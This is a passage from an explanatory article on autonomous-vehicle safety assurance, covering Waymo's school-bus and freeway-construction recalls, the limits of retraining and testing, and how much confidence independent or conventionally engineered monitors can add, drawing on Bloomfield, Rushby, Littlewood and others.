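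The later violations may have had causes other than the original fault. In January, for example, a car passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The rate of violations may also have fallen even though most of them came after the fix, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the query came almost a year after the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

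Waymo also cites its overall record, claiming in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. It reported no collisions from the school-bus fault. (In January 2026, a Waymo car did hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph.) A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault in a situation that makes up a tiny share of its driving. Koopman adds that if the fault was new, as Waymo says it was, the fleet's earlier miles were no guide to it, because the cars were running different software.

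### Closed freeway lanes

A second series of errors began in April 2026. In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

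Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one, which reduces the danger if the software recognises the zone too late to avoid entering it.

Cars then entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Waymo released another update on 6 November, and Wilkins reports that three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. However, the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars to 5 November. If these are the same cars, their error is not evidence against the update.

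*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department's concerns included construction zones and an incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo replied that nobody had crashed or been injured near the construction site, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

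Press reports give different numbers of vehicles for these actions, partly because they confuse one recall with another:

| Action | Date | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| First school-bus inquiry | 17 October 2025 | About 2,000 |
| School-bus recall | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Freeway construction recall | June 2026 | 3,871 |
| School-bus recall query | 6 November 2026 | 2,895 |
| Closed-lane and police-signal recalls | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 |

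The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recall covered 3,871 vehicles, but Waymo's filing with NHTSA gives that number for the June recall. The November figure of 4,488 comes from Rivers.

A ban removes a situation from the ODD, and it works even if nobody understands the fault. Waymo did this when it restricted freeway driving in April and May. It could have done something similar for school buses. Koopman suggests that the cars could have used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses, or carried safety drivers.

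### Why retraining is an uncertain repair

When ordinary software fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and work out which other functions depend on them. A learned component has no faulty lines to correct, so engineers collect examples of the error, add them to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining can change any of the network's weights, so it can also change the output in situations unrelated to the error.

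A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose a car waits behind a stopped vehicle if the following score is at least 1, and otherwise drives past:

score = w₁ · (large vehicle stopped ahead) + w₂ · (red lights flashing)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The car wrongly drives past school buses, so engineers train the model on a bus until its score reaches 1.4. Both inputs are 1 for the bus, so each training step raises both weights equally:

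| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w₁ and w₂ | 0.8 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.3 |
| School bus | 0.8, drives past | 1.4, waits |
| Parked lorry, no lights | 0.8, drives past | 1.1, waits |

The car now stops for school buses but also gets stuck behind parked lorries. Training data with parked lorries would have prevented this, but only if someone had thought to include them. In a real network, nobody can foresee all such side effects by inspecting the weights.

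Waymo did not say in its recall report whether the new prediction method involved retraining a network. Either way, the school-bus fault was a similar side effect, because changing the predictions altered how the cars behaved around buses.

A passed test does not show that the fault is gone, because the test scenes usually resemble incidents engineers already know about, and the next closure may look different. In Phoenix, for example, the cars missed signs at the ramps, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones.

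A pass is even less informative after repeated attempts. A retrained network that still makes the error in one of every 100 encounters with a school bus has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 randomly chosen encounters. If engineers retrain it five times and every version is equally faulty, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. They can avoid this by keeping a fresh set of scenes for the final test, but scenes of rare situations are hard to collect.

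Engineers can also release new software to a few cars first. This limits the harm from a new fault, but a rare fault may not show up in time. Waymo received its 12 citations within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had given the August release to only 5% of its fleet, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles a week and received their first citation after 12 weeks on average. Also counting violations that drew no citation would have given an earlier warning.

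### Whether imperfect repairs still pay

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a more encouraging result from a statistical model by Bishop. In this model, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault is discovered and some repairs are imperfect.

A calculation much simpler than Bishop's model shows why this is possible. Suppose a system starts with N faults. Engineers notice each failure with probability d, and their repair removes the fault with probability r but introduces a new, equally frequent one with probability b. Each failure then reduces the number of faults by d·(r − b) on average, so if r is greater than b,

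expected failures before all faults are gone = N / (d · (r − b))

With ten faults, half of all failures noticed, r = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the fleet can expect about 29 failures in total. If the faults were never repaired and each caused one failure per million miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have 20 failures every week for as long as it operated. Repairs bring no lasting improvement if b is as large as r.

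Engineers cannot assume that retraining a network to repair one fault will rarely introduce others, because a single round of training can affect its behaviour anywhere. The new faults may also be more frequent or more dangerous than the old one. Engineers can estimate whether retraining helps more than it harms by running the old and new versions on a large set of recorded drives and counting how many wrong outputs become right and how many right ones become wrong. This estimate covers only the situations in the recordings.

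The calculation also assumes a fixed set of faults, but a fleet that expands to new cities and roads keeps encountering situations that can expose other faults. And d may be low where no camera or witness records the violations.

If Waymo's account is complete, citations for passing school buses have stopped. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times in the autumn despite the June repair, but it is impossible to tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many freeway miles they drove before and after the repair.

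Learning from failures is also acceptable only if the early ones are unlikely to kill anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby note that commercial aircraft must be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, which gives engineers a chance to discover the fault from a lesser incident. Waymo argued similarly to NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while driving past the school buses. That safeguard relies on perception, and a bus may hide a child stepping out from in front of it until the last moment.

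## How much confidence a monitor can add

Before a fleet goes into service, engineers must show that fatal failures will be very rare. They call a system assured if evidence and argument support the claim that it will fail no more often than a stated rate. For an airliner, that rate is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, which would put them in the same range as airliners.

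### What testing can show

Suppose a system has run for n hours without a failure, and nobody knows anything else about it. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the probability of another m hours without a failure is

n / (n + m)

After n hours of testing without a failure, the probability of running another n hours without one is one half. An even chance of a billion hours without a failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or roughly 115,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, it would need almost ten years to cover a billion miles, and the result would count only if the software stayed the same throughout.

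Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it feasible to show by testing that a system meets a lower reliability target, failing on no more than about one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The tests must be a random sample of the situations that occur in service, and the testers must know the right response to each.

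### Starting from a justified belief

Regulators can certify airliners because reviewers examine the software instead of treating it as an unknown. Suppose the review leaves them 95% confident that the software contains no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without a failure then make another 10n likely. The method is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only the beliefs an assessor can defend and makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else. Even with the least favourable failure rate for a faulty program, the chance of another 10n hours without a failure is 96%. Without the review, it would be 1 in 11. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the initial 95% confidence, so testing cannot make up for a poor review.

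*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect the software of an autonomous vehicle to be free of faults, because it relies on machine learning. An assessor can still start from a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that a vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The goal is to become 95% confident that it fails in at most one in 1,000. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 if the belief is right and just over one in 1,000 if it is wrong. After n scenarios without a failure,

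confidence = θ · 0.9999ⁿ / (θ · 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) · 0.999ⁿ)

| Initial confidence θ | Failure-free scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| No stated belief, all rates equally plausible | about 3,000 |
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | about 830 |

At 50% confidence, the pessimistic assumptions add more testing than the belief removes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high.

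Evidence also becomes weaker when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a vehicle's winter record counts as evidence for summer. In the calculation, an assessor is 80% confident of a low failure rate in each season and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. The calculation assumes the vehicle itself stays the same.

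Staged deployment further reduces the testing needed before launch. A fleet may need a billion safe hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year, when few vehicles are on the road. With the tenfold gain from a good review, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin, and each year's operation would provide evidence for the next. Koopman criticises this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is a justified prior belief. Early users still bear a higher estimated risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider ethical as long as the risk is acceptable at every stage. The approach also assumes that the future will resemble the past. A software update can make that assumption false, as Waymo's did for the way its vehicles handled school buses.

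*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a log of 50,000 monitor decisions with two missed errors and two false alarms. An assessor who knows only that there were four failures may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even while trying to be cautious. Labelling the decisions is also difficult, because when a monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to find out whether the braking was necessary.

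### Multiplying two small numbers

A monitor seems to offer a way around the limits of testing. Engineers might show that a main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and that a separately developed monitor also fails on one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in 100 million, a rate that nobody could establish by testing the pair. In general,

P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the main system has failed)

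The argument depends on the monitor missing only one in 10,000 of the main system's failures. If it misses one in a hundred, the pair fails on one demand in a million, a hundred times the predicted rate.

A monitor can be more likely to fail when the main system fails, even if the two designs have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, perhaps because of low sun, and each system independently fails on 1% of the hard demands and never on the others. Each then fails on one demand in 10,000 overall. But whenever the main system fails, the demand is hard, so the monitor has a 1% chance of failing too.

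Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence at such low rates. Engineers would need about 100 million demands to observe even one joint failure at the predicted rate. A more modest claim is more practical to test. If a monitor catches all of 300 randomly sampled failures of the main system, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such failures.

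### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

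Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

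Supporters of writing several versions of a program disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it. The original paper covered one application and small programs, and it concluded that extra versions may help less than theory predicts, not that they are useless. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight controls with diverse software have accumulated enormous experience, apparently without a critical failure where designers used that diversity. This record supports diversity in general, but an engineer cannot use it to determine how much a particular monitor will add.

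### Correlated errors in AI models

AI models may be more alike than those students were, since developers often train them on similar data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which again had substantial failures in common. It also describes a study in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

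A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more closely correlated errors, so they will not necessarily be better at catching each other's mistakes.

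Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that, on open-ended tasks, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations implied. On some multiple-choice tests, however, at least one model was almost always right.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much correlation matters:

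P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in up to 5% if they are not.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge whether statements were true, reading the judgements from the models' internal values. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the judgements.

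Correlation raises the joint failure rate by a far larger factor when errors are rare. For two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the joint failure rate from one in 100 million to about one in a million. With a correlation of 0.26, it would be about one in 38,000, so the second system would prevent only three-quarters of the first one's failures. The 0.26 figure comes from language models and can't be assumed to hold for a car's detectors, but an engineer who claims a joint failure rate of one in 100 million has to explain why the real correlation is practically zero.

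Using different kinds of sensors helps because a condition that disables one may not affect another. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. But different sensors can still fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object because their algorithms sometimes have trouble separating it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect hard cases to keep appearing no matter how many are collected, and ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as in the Cruise accident.

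### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. They started from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two subsystems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so its engineers had to show only that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call a subsystem perfect if it will never fail critically, however long it is used.

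Let p_A be the probability that the main subsystem fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one is not perfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The whole system fails on a demand only if both subsystems fail.
2. A perfect subsystem never fails, so the whole system can fail only if the simple subsystem is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect simple subsystem fails every time the main one does.
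4. Whether the simple subsystem is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of the main subsystem on one demand therefore says nothing about it, and the probabilities multiply.

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The worst-case assumption already allows an imperfect monitor to fail on every demand that the main system fails on, so hard demands do not undermine this result as they did with two fallible systems.

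In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes. With C at one in 100,000, p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100,

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B = 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000. If p_A and p_B both improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends that nobody claim a lower figure than that for common causes.

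An Airbus A340 had such a failure over Europe in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft relied on the one it rated healthier, but that computer could not transmit its commands. A separate unit measured the fuel levels independently and raised an alarm, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that alarm unless both control computers had failed. A mistaken rule for judging the computers' health had disabled both the pumping and the warning.

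Assessors who are unsure of the probabilities can instead "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident of the same for p_B, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to subsystems that are only "quasi-perfect".

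The argument suits a monitor that compares a drone's position with the edge of its permitted airspace, because such a program can be short enough for engineers to prove that it meets its specification. Littlewood and Rushby recommend deriving the monitored property from the safety argument for the whole system, since the requirements of individual components may be wrong. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software behaved as designed, but the car still killed a pedestrian.

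A learned monitor does not qualify as possibly perfect because, as Bensalem and colleagues observe, failures of learned models are too easy to find. If the monitor is certainly imperfect, p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A, the failure rate of the main system alone. The monitor may still catch most errors, but engineers have to measure how many and can claim only what their measurements support.

### Who monitors a learned monitor?

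If a learned monitor needs another monitor, and that one is also learned, the problem repeats itself. Bloomfield and Rushby end the regress with a conventionally engineered guard. They call a system assuredly guarded if guards without any learned parts, even in their perception, can enforce its critical properties. A system whose guards depend on learned perception is unassuredly guarded. They compare eight designs:

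| Design | Assured? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning without a guard | No | Nothing catches an error |
| Conventional backup guard with its own sensing | Yes | Interventions may be crude and frequent |
| Conventional check of actions against the learned world model | No | Cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from the model |
| Action check plus conventional backup | Yes | Perception errors still reach the backup |
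| Action check with a separate learned world model | No | Neither world model is assured |
| Action check with one world model built by two different perception systems | Weakly | Both systems may miss the same object |
| Two perception systems, action check and conventional backup | Yes | Interventions should be rarer but are still crude |
| The same, with several backups for narrow sets of conditions | Yes | Another assured component has to recognise the conditions |

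In designs that combine learned guards with a conventional backup, the safety claim depends on the backup. The learned guards only have to reduce how often it intervenes, so modest evidence about them is enough. For example, a car's main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The backup would detect an obstruction and brake hard. A learned guard that also detected an unidentified obstruction could change lanes before the backup had to brake.

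Nuclear power stations use a similar sequence. A limitation system acts before the shutdown system to keep the plant within safe limits and avoid expensive shutdowns.

"Assured" in the table applies only to the hazards that the backup covers. A geofence can cover every hazard that matters for a drone over empty land, but emergency braking covers a much smaller share of the hazards on a road. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. The conventional lidar monitor in Perception Simplex is proven only for obstacles that stand still or move away. A self-driving car can therefore have an assured backup and still depend on learned perception for most of its safety.

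### Trusting learned parts little, or making them trustworthy

Bloomfield and Rushby favour trusting learned components as little as possible. The best argument for this is that engineers can make a strong claim about the whole system without understanding the network. The claim can also hold after retraining, because new weights change p_A, which engineers have to estimate again, but don't affect whether a separate, simple monitor is perfect. Engineers have long handled commercial software of uncertain quality in much the same way. Attempts to guarantee the networks themselves have so far succeeded only for relatively simple systems, and mostly prove that outputs are stable, not that they are correct.

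The opposing view is that engineers should make learned components trustworthy. The strongest argument for this is that a guard can only respond to what it perceives. A simple obstacle detector cannot read a traffic light or recognise that a child is about to step off the kerb, so learned perception will affect safety even if no one has good grounds to trust it. Better perception can also detect a hazard earlier, when slowing gently is still enough.

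Hawkins and colleagues describe how to build such confidence. Developers first decide what the component must do for the system to be safe, such as identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. They then make this measurable, for instance by requiring that the box drawn around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. They must support the claim that the component meets these requirements with evidence about the data, training, testing and deployment. The method also allows weaker requirements for a learned component if non-learned components provide redundancy, so it is compatible with guards.

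For the drone, minimal trust is clearly better, because a conventional monitor can enforce the whole requirement. For a car in city traffic, engineers need both approaches, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept. But a safety argument for a perception network still depends heavily on testing, and a billion hours of testing is infeasible however well the argument is organised.

### What standards ask of monitors

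Aviation rules address monitors mainly through the design of the whole aircraft. American and EASA guidance lists eleven principles of fail-safe design, including backups and warnings. According to Fenn and colleagues, the guidance suggests that designers will usually need to combine at least two of them. For unmanned aircraft, the 2017 edition of the industry standard ASTM F3269 endorses using conventionally engineered components to check complex functions during operation.

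For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough, and calls for safety measures during operation as well as development. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. A monitor can supply these indicators even if it never has to intervene.
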